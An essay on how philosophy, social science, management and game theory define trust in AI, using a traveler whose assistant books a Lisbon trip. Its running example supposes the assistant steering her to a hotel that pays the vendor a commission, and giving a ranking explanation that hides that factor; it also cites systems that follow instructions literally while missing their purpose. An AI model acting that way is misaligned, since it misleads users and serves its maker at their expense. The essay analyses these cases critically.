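# What it means to trust an AI system: definitions from philosophy, social science and game theory

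## What do people mean when they say they trust an AI system?

Trust in an AI system is an attitude in which a person expects the system to do something that matters to them, knows that it may not, and goes ahead anyway. Most researchers would accept a definition like this, but they disagree about what exactly the person has to expect. Philosophers, sociologists, economists and engineers all defined trust long before people could delegate tasks to a chatbot, and research on AI has borrowed from all of them.

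Suppose a woman has to be in Lisbon on a Saturday for her sister's wedding. She gives an AI assistant her dates, budget and card details, tells it to book flights and a hotel, and closes the laptop. She is the trustor (the party who trusts) and the assistant is the trustee (the party she trusts). Her trust is limited to this task, and she might never let the same assistant choose her doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry takes the usual formula from Russell Hardin, who held that trust generally has three parts: A trusts B to do X. The X matters because A needs to think B competent only at X, not at everything.

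She is vulnerable because she could lose something if the assistant does not do what she expects. If it booked the wrong Saturday, she would lose the fare and miss the wedding. She is also uncertain, since she cannot see which flights the assistant passed over or why. If she were certain of the outcome, she would not need trust. She could reduce her risk by capping the price or approving each booking before she pays, but past some point, the more she monitors and constrains the assistant, the less she is trusting it. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review of research on coding assistants, identifies the inability to monitor the trustee as essential to the philosophical idea of trust, whereas psychologists emphasize the risk that the trustor perceives.

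Reliance requires less than trust. In the philosopher Richard Holton's account, to rely on something happening is to plan on the supposition that it will. The woman relies on the assistant when she takes the Friday off and tells her sister that she will land at noon, and she can do both while having doubts. *A Survey on Trust Management for Mobile Ad Hoc Networks* (Cho, Swami and Chen, 2011) repeats an example of someone who would refuse to climb down from the third floor on an old rope in a fire drill but may well use the same rope in a real fire, with no change in their opinion of it. Similarly, *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) points out that people may use software because it is convenient, because an employer requires it or because they have no workable alternative. The number of people who use a system is therefore poor evidence of how many trust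 it. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus some further condition, but they disagree about what that condition is.

Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the trustee, which here is the assistant. Cho and colleagues define trust as the trustor's subjective probability that the trustee will behave as expected, and trustworthiness as the actual probability that it will. Suppose the woman puts the chance of a correct booking at 95 percent, but the assistant gets such bookings right 70 times in 100. Her trust exceeds its trustworthiness by 25 percentage points, so she is taking a bigger risk than she believes. If she put the chance at 40 percent, she would probably spend the evening making the booking herself and lose the help of an assistant that is more reliable than she thought.

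Treating trust as a probability is convenient, but it assumes a disputed view of what trust is. On this view, trust can rest on any reason for assigning a high probability, such as habit, good engineering or a vendor's fear of lawsuits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such theories "risk-assessment views" and reports the standard complaint that they don't distinguish trusting someone from merely relying on them.

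### Why the definition matters

Everyday speech does not settle what people mean when they say they trust an AI system. The philosopher Juri Viehoff (2023) observes that people readily talk about trusting non-human things. They say that they trust Google Maps to find the fastest route, that they do not trust the vacuum robot to clean the apartment properly, and that they wonder whether to trust a phone battery on a long run. The word "trust" therefore cannot always imply a moral relationship.

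People often use moral language when asked what they mean by trust. For *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025), a study of concepts of trust among Africans, researchers asked respondents to describe briefly what trust meant to them, without specifying trust in AI. Forty-eight answers explicitly included both people and non-people, with phrases such as "human or machine". Another 29 mentioned only people, and five were unclear. Respondents tended to mix the qualities people want from a system with honesty, tolerance, integrity and respect. One wrote of a truthful relationship with someone or something that cannot lie. Because the question did not mention AI, the answers do not show how the same people would describe an AI system such as a booking assistant. Still, most of the literature has less evidence than this. According to *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), the debate over trustworthy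 AI includes almost no inquiry into what the people who must trust these systems mean by the word.

Whether a particular case counts as trust depends on the definition. Suppose the woman lets the assistant book her trip because the company behind it would risk losing her subscription if the trip went badly. She has no opinion on whether anyone cares about her or owes her anything. A theorist who thinks of trust as a bet on incentives would call this a clear case of trust, but a follower of the philosopher Annette Baier would call it reliance. Baier distinguishes the two by how people react to failure. People who trusted can feel betrayed, or at least let down, whereas people who only relied are disappointed, as they are when an alarm clock breaks.

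Or suppose that the assistant picks a good hotel that costs forty euros a night more than an equally good one next door, because the vendor earns a commission on it. Nobody has attacked her, her card is safe, and she gets to the wedding. The assistant met her expectations if she trusted it only not to be hostile, but not if she trusted it to act in her best interest. She may never find out that she overpaid. If a questionnaire had asked her beforehand whether she trusted the assistant, she would have answered "yes" with either meaning in mind.

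### How the list of definitions reached AI research

Papers on trust in AI often begin with a brief summary of how different disciplines, such as sociology and economics, define trust. One such summary can be traced through earlier texts to work on a subject far removed from chatbots.

A mobile ad hoc network is a temporary network of wireless devices that pass messages to one another without central infrastructure. Cho and colleagues surveyed trust in these networks in 2011 with battlefields in mind, where devices drop out and an enemy may have compromised some of those that remain. Each device therefore needs a way to determine which of its neighbors it can rely on. The researchers wanted a measure of trust for this purpose and looked to other fields for ideas.

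Their sociology entry comes from Diego Gambetta, who defines trust as the subjective probability, held in advance, that a person or group will perform specific actions that affect the person judging. Their economics entry describes risky action under uncertainty by rational parties who maximize their own interest. It uses the Prisoner's Dilemma as an illustration (a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, though both would gain if both cooperated). For psychology, they begin with Wikipedia's account of how a child learns trust from its caregivers, then add the work of psychologists such as Morton Deutsch, who defined trust as confidence in finding what one desires from another rather than what one fears. The philosophy entry draws on the Stanford Encyclopedia and on Bernd Lahno's review of Olli Lagerspetz's book *Trust: The Tacit Demand*. The phrase "moral relationship"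 comes from that review and has since spread widely.

None of this is a fault in a survey of network protocols, because the engineers were looking for ideas about trust that they could use. They conclude that a trust metric should reflect potential risk, context, each party's own interest, learning from experience, and perhaps the reliability of the system, but they leave out the moral relationship.

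Four years later, Jin-Hee Cho returned to the subject in a broader survey, *A Survey on Trust Modeling* (Cho, Chan and Adali, 2015), which covers networks that combine communication protocols, information exchange, social interactions and the motives of the people involved. The survey treats international relations as a separate discipline and, drawing on Andrew Kydd's work on trust and mistrust between states, describes trust there as the belief that another state will return cooperation. In economics, it describes trust in terms of rational gain under risk. The two ideas overlap but are not the same. A government that scraps some of its missiles in the hope that its rival will follow is counting on cooperation in return, whereas someone who buys a bond because default would be expensive for the issuer is counting only on the issuer's incentives.

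The catalog then entered AI research in a much shorter form. After a May 2018 workshop on trust and intelligent machines at Edinburgh Napier University, twelve participants, including Andras and Esterle, wrote *Trusting Intelligent Machines*, which opens with roughly one sentence for each field. The article cites the 2015 survey, Gambetta and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama for the general remark that trust matters in many contexts. The definitions that follow have no citations, so the evidence for where they came from is their wording, which for philosophy, psychology and economics is close to that of the earlier surveys. The article merges economics and international relations into a single entry about calculated incentives. It defines trust in social life as the expectation of "cooperative, supportive, and non-hostile behavior". The 2011 entry on sociology has nothing quite like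 this, although it mentions Niklas Luhmann's view that trust helps people build cooperation.

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025), a study of a widely used trust questionnaire, shortens the list again. It covers four fields in about a line each, and its wording is so close to that of Andras and colleagues that the similarity is probably not a coincidence.

| Field | Cho and colleagues, 2011 | Andras and colleagues, 2018 | Scharowski and colleagues, 2025 |
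|---|---|---|---|
| Social life | Subjective probability that another party will perform actions that affect the trustor | Expectation of cooperative, supportive and non-hostile behavior | Anticipation of non-hostile behavior |
| Psychology | A cognitive process of learning from experience, starting with caregivers | Cognitive learning from experiences of trusting others | Cognitive learning from experience |
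| Philosophy | A moral relationship, with a risk of betrayal | Taking a risk on the basis of a moral relationship | Rooted in moral relationships |
| Economics | Risky action by rational parties who pursue their own interest | Calculated incentives, modeled with game theory (one entry with international relations) | Often modeled with game theory |
| Management | Willingness to be vulnerable, in view of the other's ability, integrity and benevolence | Exposing vulnerability on the assumption that the other will not exploit it | No entry |
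| Automation | Attitude that an agent will help accomplish a person's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability | Probability of reliable behavior under uncertainty | Outside the list, as the study's working definition |

### What the shortening removed

The social entry changed most, because the short version requires only non-hostile behavior, while the long one requires cooperative and supportive behavior. A stranger on a train who ignores everyone is non-hostile but doesn't help anyone. The assistant with the overpriced hotel passes the short version of the test but arguably fails the long one, since steering a customer toward a commission is hard to describe as support. Gambetta's definition sets no fixed bar for trust, because the bar depends on which actions the trustor has in mind, but someone who knew only the short version would conclude that social scientists set it very low.

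The economics entry lost the part that described trust. "Calculated incentives" gives the reader some idea of what a trustor is supposed to be thinking about. A reader who learns that economists model trust with game theory learns very little about what they take trust to be, because game theory is a mathematical toolkit that people use to study auctions and arms races as readily as friendship. Reciprocity had already lost the separate place it had in 2015, when Andras and colleagues folded international relations into economics. By 2025, international relations was no longer on the list.

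The definition attributed to philosophy lost the element of risk, which is odd because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens its entry on trust with the danger of trusting. A bigger problem is that the definition was based from the start on one reviewer's summary of one author's book, although philosophers have never agreed on what trust requires. Some think a trustworthy party must act from goodwill, others from moral obligation, and Hardin thinks self-interest is enough if the trustee has a stake in keeping the relationship going. The disciplinary labels are also a rough guide at best, since Gambetta represents sociology in the 2011 survey but appears in the encyclopedia among the risk-assessment theorists that philosophers argue with.

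The definition of trust in automation changed more subtly. The 2011 survey took its definition from John Lee and Katrina See, who study how people use automated systems and define trust as an attitude of the person. Andras and colleagues instead describe trust in automation as a feature of entities that one can calculate as a probability of reliable behavior. The other researchers discussed here call such a feature of the trustee trustworthiness. The slip matters in practice because an engineer can make a booking assistant more reliable without changing what any traveler believes about it.

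It would be unfair to make too much of the list, since it appears in a few introductory sentences and Scharowski and colleagues do not build their study on it. In the next paragraph they adopt Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They choose it because it is the most widely used in the field, accounts for risk, and applies to both chatbots and cars. This definition includes vulnerability, which the list's entry for philosophy leaves out. At most, the list misleads readers who take it as a summary of what the disciplines think.

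*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) also compares definitions of trust across disciplines. It reports that economists reduce trust to calculation or institutional guarantees, management scholars define it as willingness to be vulnerable, and philosophers treat it as reliance with an extra factor. It concludes that the definitions converge on accepting vulnerability, backed by perceptions of competence, integrity and reliability. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, published this year, uses a working definition of trust as ordinary users' generalized positive expectations that a system will perform and interact in ways that warrant confidence under uncertainty. These definitions agree that trust involves risk, but that agreement leaves open what the person is counting on. The traveler to Lisbon accepts vulnerability whether she is counting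 on the assistant's loyalty, its harmlessness or its maker's fear of losing her business.

The definitions differ in what a person who trusts an AI assistant expects. On the best-interest definition, which is common in AI research, she trusts the assistant if she believes it will act in her best interest and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. On the moral account, she expects goodwill, a kept commitment or a met obligation, so a failure would be a betrayal. On the non-hostile-conduct account, she expects the assistant to cooperate, or at least to do her no harm. On the strategic account, she takes a risk because the other side's incentives make it likely enough to honor her trust.

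## What does it mean to trust an AI to act in the user's best interest?

Under the best-interest definition, trusting someone means believing that they will act in one's best interest and accepting vulnerability. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) give this as the common basic definition of trust between people in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They credit it to a 1995 paper on trust in organizations and concede in a footnote that many sociologists find it too simple. They use it only as a starting point, and their own definition of trust in AI does not include the words "best interest".

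On this definition, trust requires both believing that the assistant will act in the user's best interest and relying on it. The traveler to Lisbon doesn't trust the assistant if she believes it will do its best for her but refuses to give it her card number. Nor does she trust it if she hands over the number without that belief, only because her lunch break ends in ten minutes and she has nobody else to ask.

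Jacovi and colleagues hold that acceptance also requires the trustor to recognize the risk, seeing both that an outcome would be bad for her and that it could occur. Someone who already knows the capital of Australia isn't trusting a chatbot when he asks it for the answer, because he doesn't depend on its reply. Requiring the trustor to recognize the risk makes the belief half of the definition slightly awkward, since the traveler has to believe that the assistant will act in her interest while also thinking that it might not. She can do both as long as "believes" means something short of certainty.

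Their example is a model that scores applicants for credit. A loan officer who follows its scores risks lending to someone who later defaults. If she thinks the scores cannot be wrong, she sees no risk and so is not trusting the model, however closely she follows it. The applicant's risk is that the bank turns him down or charges him too much for a loan he deserves. He trusts the model if he believes it will work in his interest.

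Two people can trust the same system to do different things, and it may be unable to do both. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans, and 900 of them would repay. With a strict cutoff, the bank lends to 600, of whom six default. The loan officer has good reason to be pleased, since 99 percent of her loans are repaid. But the bank turns down 306 people who would have repaid, about a third of all such applicants.

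### Where the "best interest" came from

The best-interest definition of trust is credited to *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, but the paper's own definition does not mention anyone's best interest. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to do a particular thing that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. If a traveler trusts an AI assistant to book a hotel, and it books an overpriced one that earns the vendor a commission, then on the 1995 definition the assistant did what she trusted it to do, unless her expectation also covered the price.

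Interests matter earlier, as part of the reasons people have for trusting. Mayer and colleagues collected more than twenty earlier accounts of what leads people to trust and reduced them to three perceived qualities of the trustee. Ability covers the skills that matter in some domain, so a company may trust an engineer with a calculation but not with a call to its most important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes the trustee wants to do her good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is her perception that the trustee sticks to principles she finds acceptable. A firm that consistently pursues profit at all costs lacks integrity in this sense unless she accepts that principle.

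They use the case of an employee choosing a mentor to show that a person can have some of these qualities without the others. She wonders whether she can tell a senior manager about her mistakes. If the manager is able and honest but has no particular attachment to her, he may use what she tells him to help the company at her expense. If he is devoted to her but doesn't understand office politics, he may tell the wrong person and damage her career.

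Mayer and colleagues insist that these qualities lead to trust and are not trust itself. The best-interest definition blurs that distinction. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) explains benevolence as the extent to which the trustee has the trustor's best interests at heart, so somebody most likely took one of the three reasons for trusting and wrote it into the definition. But the definition leaves out what the trustee wants, which is what benevolence concerns, and mentions only what the trustee will do. A mechanic who cares nothing for his customers but repairs every car perfectly would satisfy it. This makes the definition convenient to apply to machines.

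The scope also changes. A person can usually tell whether the other party performed a particular action, but her best interest depends on all of the action's effects on her, including those she never considered. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) quotes both definitions, one for trust between people and the other for trust in organizations. It does not present either as a version of the other, which seems the right way to read them.

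Lee and See's definition in *Trust in automation* (2004) falls between the two because it refers to the person's goals. A goal is usually broader than a single action but need not be good for the person who has it. Lee and See also disagree with Mayer and colleagues about what kind of mental state trust is. They use a standard model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to behavior, and they class trust as an attitude. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is an intention. The difference matters when studying operators at work. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still run the plant by hand because he does not have time to switch it on. A researcher who equated trust with the decision to use the controller would wrongly conclude that he distrusts it.

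Lee and See then translate the three qualities into terms that suit machines. The last column of the table shows how these terms apply to the trip to Lisbon.

| Quality of a person (Mayer and colleagues) | Quality of automation (Lee and See) | What the traveler could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the system does, and how reliably | How many of its past bookings were correct? |
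| Integrity | Process: whether its algorithms suit the situation and the user's goals | How does it rank hotels? |
| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as they intended | Did the vendor build it to help travelers or to sell rooms? |

Benevolence is the hardest of the three to apply to machines. Lee and See acknowledge that automation lacks intentions, although loyalty and benevolence are among the most central elements of trust between people. They argue that a system embodies the intentions of its designers, who build it for a purpose. By 2004, then, a machine's benevolence had become largely a question about the people who made it. McGrath and colleagues describe purpose as a proxy for how the user sees the designer.

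### From best interest to contract

Jacovi and colleagues make the definition more precise in two stages. They first equate acting in someone's best interest with avoiding events that are unfavorable to her. This is easier to apply but sounds like a much lower standard. An adviser who leaves a client's savings in an account that pays no interest has not lost any of her money, but hardly anyone would say that he acted in her best interest. Jacovi and colleagues could reply that a missed gain can also be an unfavorable event, as the refused loan is in their own example. But then the list of events to avoid has no obvious end, and somebody has to specify which ones count.

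Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model's correctness should mean being able to anticipate when it will be right. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about a bank's loan applicants, half of whom have salaries and half of whom are self-employed. It is right for 90 percent of the salaried applicants and 10 percent of the self-employed, so its overall accuracy is 50 percent, no better than a coin flip. A loan officer who knows only the overall accuracy would seem to have no reason to trust the model. Once an explanation reveals the pattern, she can use its answers for salaried applicants, even though the model has not improved, because she can now anticipate when it will be right.

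But a person can predict what something will do without trusting it. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. His staff can predict his reaction, so they don't bring him any. Similarly, what the loan officer learns about the self-employed applicants gives her a reason not to rely on the model in their cases. The explanation has led her to trust the model in one kind of case and distrust it in another, so there is no single answer to whether she trusts it.

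Jacovi and colleagues use the word "contract" for a specific behavior that the user expects the system to maintain. The idea derives from the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account of trust as relying on someone to keep a commitment. They hold that all trust between people and AI is trust in some contract, and that anyone who discusses such trust should say which one. The contract may be about accuracy, privacy or equal treatment, and they suggest the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI as a source of useful contracts. Whether a system maintains the expected behavior also depends on context. A medical model may do so for patients who resemble those in its training data but not for patients with unusual features.

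They illustrate the advantage with a remark by Robert Hoffman, who studies how people work with machines, about his word processor. He is sure that it will handle simple documents and equally sure that it will crash when a document is long or has several high-resolution images. His attitude doesn't fit at any single point on a scale from distrust to trust, but with contracts, one can say that he trusts the program with letters and distrusts it with illustrated books.

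Their definitions for AI, in slightly simplified wording, are these:

- A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of maintaining that contract.
- A person trusts the model with respect to the contract if she perceives it as trustworthy in this sense and accepts vulnerability to its actions. If she perceives no risk, there is no trust.
- A person distrusts the model with respect to the contract if she perceives that it is not trustworthy and therefore does not accept vulnerability.
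- Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the model's ability to keep the contract could, at least in theory, change the trust. Distrust is warranted if the model's inability to keep the contract causes it.

Distrust is more than the absence of trust. Someone who has never heard of the booking assistant neither trusts nor distrusts it. She distrusts it if she books her own flights because she expects it to mix up the dates. The formal wording improves on an earlier version in the same paper, in which A distrusts B because A believes that B *may* not act in her best interest. That belief doesn't distinguish distrust from trust, because someone who trusts B also thinks that B may let her down, or she would see no risk.

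The formal definitions no longer refer to the user's interest. If her interest matters, it does so because someone wrote it into the contract.

### Trust for the right reason

The definition of warranted trust is probably the most original part of the paper, and Jacovi and colleagues illustrate it with a polished interface. A company with a large budget can afford both good designers and good engineers, so attractive interfaces and accurate models tend to go together. A user who trusts a model because its interface looks professional will therefore often be right. But his trust is unwarranted, because he would trust the model just as much if the company put a much worse one behind the same interface. Another user, who trusts the model because of its record of correct predictions, would trust it less once it began making mistakes. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study of a clinical tool in which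 the interface could raise doctors' confidence without significantly raising their accuracy.

Unwarranted trust is not always misplaced. The first user may have an excellent model that never lets him down, but that would be luck, because his reasons did not justify trusting it.

Jacovi and colleagues remark that other researchers call warranted trust "calibrated", but trust can be one without the other. Calibration, as Lee and See use the word, means that a person's level of trust matches what the system can do. If the traveler puts the chance of a correct booking at 70 percent because she likes the logo, and the true figure is 70 percent, her trust is calibrated but unwarranted. An anxious user's trust may instead rise and fall with the system's performance but always stay 30 points too low, which makes it warranted but badly calibrated. Lee and See's other measure, resolution, describes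 how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, which is closer to the causal definition of warranted trust. Ideally a user's trust would have both good calibration and good resolution, since trust that responds to evidence but remains far too high can still lead her to miss a wedding.

Warranted trust can arise in two ways. Jacovi and colleagues call it intrinsic when it comes from the system's reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who backs up a diagnosis with respectable studies. The user has to understand how the system really reached its decision, and that process has to match her prior idea of good reasoning. An explanation alone is therefore not enough. A layperson can follow a small decision tree, a model that works through a short series of questions, but she can't judge its reasoning if she doesn't know how doctors diagnose the disease. Even a very modest prior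 idea helps, such as knowing that the number of commas in a text should not affect the decision.

Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand the *true* process, which is a demanding condition. The assistant might explain to the traveler that it compared forty hotels by price and distance from the church. If the ranking also took commissions into account, her trust would rest on a false explanation and so would not be intrinsic, though it would feel the same to her.

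Extrinsic trust comes from behavior, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. It is trust in whatever evaluation the system has passed, so both the model and the evaluation have to be trustworthy. Ideally, only a model capable of keeping the contract could pass. The evidence can be an expert's opinion, the system's record in actual use, or its results on a test set, a set of cases with known answers. An expert who vouches for a system need not trust it herself, because she may have nothing at stake. Records from actual use are realistic, but nobody controls which cases they include. A test set is less realistic but can be designed to check a particular contract. For example, one can check whether a model discriminates by race by comparing its performance on two large groups of people. The test still has to measure what was promised, and each of the several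 formal measures of fairness captures only part of what people mean by the word.

An assistant that booked the commission hotel would pass a test of whether the room was near the church and within the budget. Finding the bias would require running the same search with the commissions removed and comparing the results, which the traveler cannot do.

### Can a machine without intentions deserve more than reliance?

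Baier's distinction between betrayal and disappointment would suggest reserving the word "trust" for people and calling all of this reliance. Jacovi and colleagues disagree, because people attribute intentions to AI systems even though the systems are tools. They therefore define AI, for their purposes, as automation to which the user attributes intent. A user who attributes no intent to the system only relies on it.

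Yet Jacovi and colleagues also state that AI has no real intent, and this lets them define trustworthiness as capability. If a person is able to keep a promise and means to keep it, but catches a cold and fails, it is hard to say whether he was trustworthy. They argue that machines do not raise this difficulty, since machines have no intentions to assess and their capabilities are well defined.

The two claims are compatible, because one is about the user's psychology and the other is about the machine, but together they give odd results. Suppose the traveler and her brother both let the assistant book their flights. She thinks it is trying to help her, and he thinks of it as a search program with polite wording. Both expect it to get the dates right and accept the risk that it won't. She trusts it and he relies on it, since only she attributes intent to it. But the formal definition of trust,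 which requires perceived trustworthiness and accepted vulnerability, fits her brother just as well. The attribution of intent that distinguishes them is in the definition of AI, where a reader can easily miss it.

Worse, attributing intent to an assistant cannot help make trust in it warranted. If the traveler trusts the assistant because she thinks it means well, she would also trust a less capable one with the same warm manner, just as the other user kept trusting the system with the polished interface. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) report evidence that human-like features lead people to trust machines and can even compensate for low reliability.

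One defense of Jacovi and colleagues is that they describe how people treat AI, and it would be strange for a theory of trust to ignore how people feel when a system lets them down. They also have a precedent for basing trust on how the trustee looks to the trustor. In 1995, Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to trustees whom the trustor *perceives* as acting with a will of their own. A farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, since there is no other party to whom he makes himself vulnerable.

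Manzini and colleagues avoid the question of intent by basing trust in AI on uncertainty. AI systems are complex, opaque and increasingly autonomous, so users cannot predict them as they can predict a hammer, and on this view that is enough for the concept of trust to apply. Users can therefore trust an AI system without having to believe anything false about it. However, uncertainty alone would also make the concept apply to a farmer's reliance on rain, so the argument must rest mainly on autonomy, meaning that the system chooses its own steps toward a goal the user has set.

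Autonomy is another reason to doubt that a machine's trustworthiness is just its capability. Manzini and colleagues distinguish failures of capability from failures of goals. They cite research on systems that have the necessary skills but still don't do what their developers intended, for example by following an instruction literally while missing its purpose. Few people would call an assistant trustworthy if it could rank hotels impartially but didn't.

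Jacovi and colleagues answer that the developer's intent shows up in which contracts the model can maintain, so a product that a company built to favor its partners is not capable of being impartial. This works if "the model" means the whole product, including the company's instructions. But then "capable of keeping the contract" means something like "will keep it", and the user still has to ask what the company intends.

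Their theory doesn't cover that question. They treat trust in an AI system that comes from trust in its developer as trust between people by proxy, and leave it for future work. Duenser and Douglas consider it a mistake to leave this out. If users see an AI system as having intentions, they may also see it as responsible for what it does, and its developers can then deny responsibility. Duenser and Douglas argue that the developers are ethically responsible for a bad decision even if the AI system caused it.

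### Whose interest, and who decides what it is?

"The user's best interest" assumes that the person who depends on a system is the one using it. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) examines how researchers write about trust in AI and finds several kinds of trustor. Most of the literature concerns users, who choose to work with a system. Other trustors are subjects, who are affected by its decisions whether they like it or not, and controllers, who develop, buy, monitor or regulate it. The loan officer is a user, but the applicant is usually a subject, and the contract that satisfies the officer may be of no use to the applicant.

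The formal definitions are a poor fit for people whom a model scores, such as loan applicants. Jacovi and colleagues include the applicant only if he can choose whether to use the model. Suppose an applicant is convinced that the scores are unfair, but he needs the money and every bank in town uses the same software. He does not trust the model, because he thinks it is untrustworthy. In ordinary speech, he also strongly distrusts it, but the formal definition of distrust requires him not to accept vulnerability to the model's actions, and he is vulnerable whether he accepts it or not.

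A system can also have several users with different interests. Manzini and colleagues mention an assistant choosing a restaurant for people with different tastes. No restaurant will be best for everyone, so the assistant cannot keep a promise to serve each user's best interest.

Even with a single user, somebody has to decide what her interest is. Suppose the traveler asks for the cheapest flight, and the cheapest leaves 35 minutes to change planes in Madrid. An assistant that books it has done what she said. If it pays sixty euros more for a direct flight, it has disobeyed her but served the goal she cares about most, getting to the wedding. If it looks at her bank balance and decides that she should not go to Lisbon at all, she would be furious, even though it may be right about her finances.

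The definitions call for different actions from the assistant. Mayer and colleagues refer to a particular action, which is most naturally the risky booking, because she told the assistant to book the cheapest flight. Lee and See refer to her goals, which favor the direct flight. Her best interest could even mean canceling the trip. Philosophers have long argued over whether a person's good consists in getting what she wants or includes things she may not want, and a definition based on her best interest leaves that question open. Manzini and colleagues say that an assistant should be able to do what its user instructs and should also be aligned with her values. That is sensible, but it does not settle what the assistant should do when an instruction and a value conflict. In this case it could ask her, although she closed the laptop to avoid answering questions.

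Letting the user judge what is in her best interest seems the safest rule, and it is roughly how contracts work, since she says in advance what she expects. But people most need help in areas where they judge badly. Manzini and colleagues worry about users who let an assistant manage their money but lack the expertise to challenge its recommendations. The weakness of letting the provider judge is more obvious, since a vague standard makes it easier to present a profitable recommendation as a caring one.

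### When the provider has interests too

Manzini and colleagues describe a user who sees her assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit her preferences. In fact, the assistant is more likely to choose airlines and hotels that have paid for access to her, as its developer intended. The case resembles the example of the traveler's hotel, but on a larger scale.

To analyze such cases, they separate two things that a user may expect from an assistant or its developer. Competence means having the skills to do the job, and alignment means fitting well with her values and interests. On their account, trust in an assistant is justified, meaning deserved, only if the assistant is both competent and aligned. The developer therefore needs the competence to build a capable assistant and the competence, motives and commitments to build an aligned one. An earlier and longer treatment, *The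 Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), describes alignment trust as trust that the assistant or its developers have the right *motives*. The later wording is better because an assistant can be aligned with its user without having motives. The later account instead requires good motives of the developers, who can have them.

Alignment can fail in two ways. First, the assistant may depart from what its developer wanted. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant trained on posts from a forum where people without medical training discuss their symptoms, so that its advice is persuasive but unsafe. Better engineering would help in this case. Second, the assistant may do exactly what its developer wanted when that is bad for the user, such as steering her toward purchases that earn a commission. Better engineering then makes matters worse, because a more obedient assistant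 will steer her more reliably.

Commercial pressure gives users some protection, since developers want people to adopt their products and keep using them. But it works only to the extent that users can tell when a product is serving them badly. A traveler who never learns that she overpaid, for example, won't cancel her subscription over it. Such problems are harder for users to notice because they know far less than developers about what a system optimizes for.

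The contract theory does not handle this case well. Jacovi and colleagues say that there is no trust without a perceived risk. If it never occurs to the traveler that hotels might pay for her attention, she perceives no risk of bias, so she is not trusting the assistant to be impartial, and it has broken no contract with her. Mayer and colleagues use the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's term "confidence" for situations like hers, in which people do not consider the alternatives at all, as when they leave the house each morning without a weapon. That may describe her state of mind, but she would be right to feel cheated. An explicit contract is a good tool for testing a promise that somebody thought to make, but it leaves out the unconsidered promises that the phrase "best interest" also covered.

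The law deals with a similar problem through fiduciary duties. A fiduciary is someone who looks after another person's affairs and owes that person loyalty, as a lawyer does to a client. Fiduciaries generally may not profit from their position or act under a conflict of interest without the client's informed consent. For example, a lawyer may not take money from the other side, even if her client never told her not to. The duty exists largely because clients cannot list in advance everything a fiduciary should not do.

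Some theorists include this idea in their definition of trust. Lee and See quote the sociologist Bernard Barber, who in 1983 distinguished the expectation that people will perform their roles competently from the expectation that they will meet a fiduciary obligation to put others' interests above their own. The distinction between competence and alignment, made four decades later, is much the same. Barber's version is stricter, because an assistant might be aligned with its user's interests most of the time and still put its maker's first whenever the two conflict.

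Users may assume that such a duty exists when it does not. Manzini and colleagues suggest that someone who asks an AI assistant for medical advice may expect it to be committed to her health, much as patients trust doctors because doctors have professional duties. But the assistant has taken no oath, and suing it would make little sense. Any duty of loyalty to the user has to fall on a person or a company, which fits Duenser and Douglas's view that responsibility stays with the developers. For the booking assistant, a fiduciary duty would require the vendor either to refuse the commission or to disclose it and get the traveler's agreement. She could then decide whether the free assistant was worth forty euros a night.

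This kind of loyalty is easiest to owe to one client at a time. A lawyer can decline to represent both sides in a dispute, but a company whose assistant has millions of users cannot easily avoid serving two who want the last ticket to the same concert. A duty to the customer also would not help a loan applicant, because the company that sells the scoring model has the bank as its customer.

A duty that courts enforced would also change the kind of attitude the user has. Manzini and colleagues report that some philosophers call it confidence, in a different sense from Luhmann's, when people rely on laws and professional rules because they cannot judge anyone's motives. Mayer and colleagues observe that strong controls can keep trust from developing, because people attribute good behavior to the controls. If the vendor had to refund every hidden commission and expected to get caught, the traveler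 could hand over her card without any opinion of the vendor's loyalty.

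## What does trust require beyond reliance, on the moral account?

Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguishes betrayal from disappointment using the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbors in Königsberg, who, according to legend, set their clocks by his daily walk. If Kant had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them but would not have betrayed them, because they had relied only on his habits, which had nothing to do with them.

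Suppose that the traveler to Lisbon has a cat, and a neighbor agrees to feed it while she is away. If he forgets, she has a complaint against him that nobody in Königsberg had against Kant. In both cases someone planned around what another person would do, and he didn't do it, so the difference must lie in what the traveler expected of her neighbor beyond the act itself. Many philosophers therefore distinguish trust from mere reliance by saying that to trust someone is to rely on her in such a way that she could betray you. Kirton (2018), in *Matters of Interpersonal Trust*, calls this the "reliance plus" view and describes it as the dominant one in philosophy.

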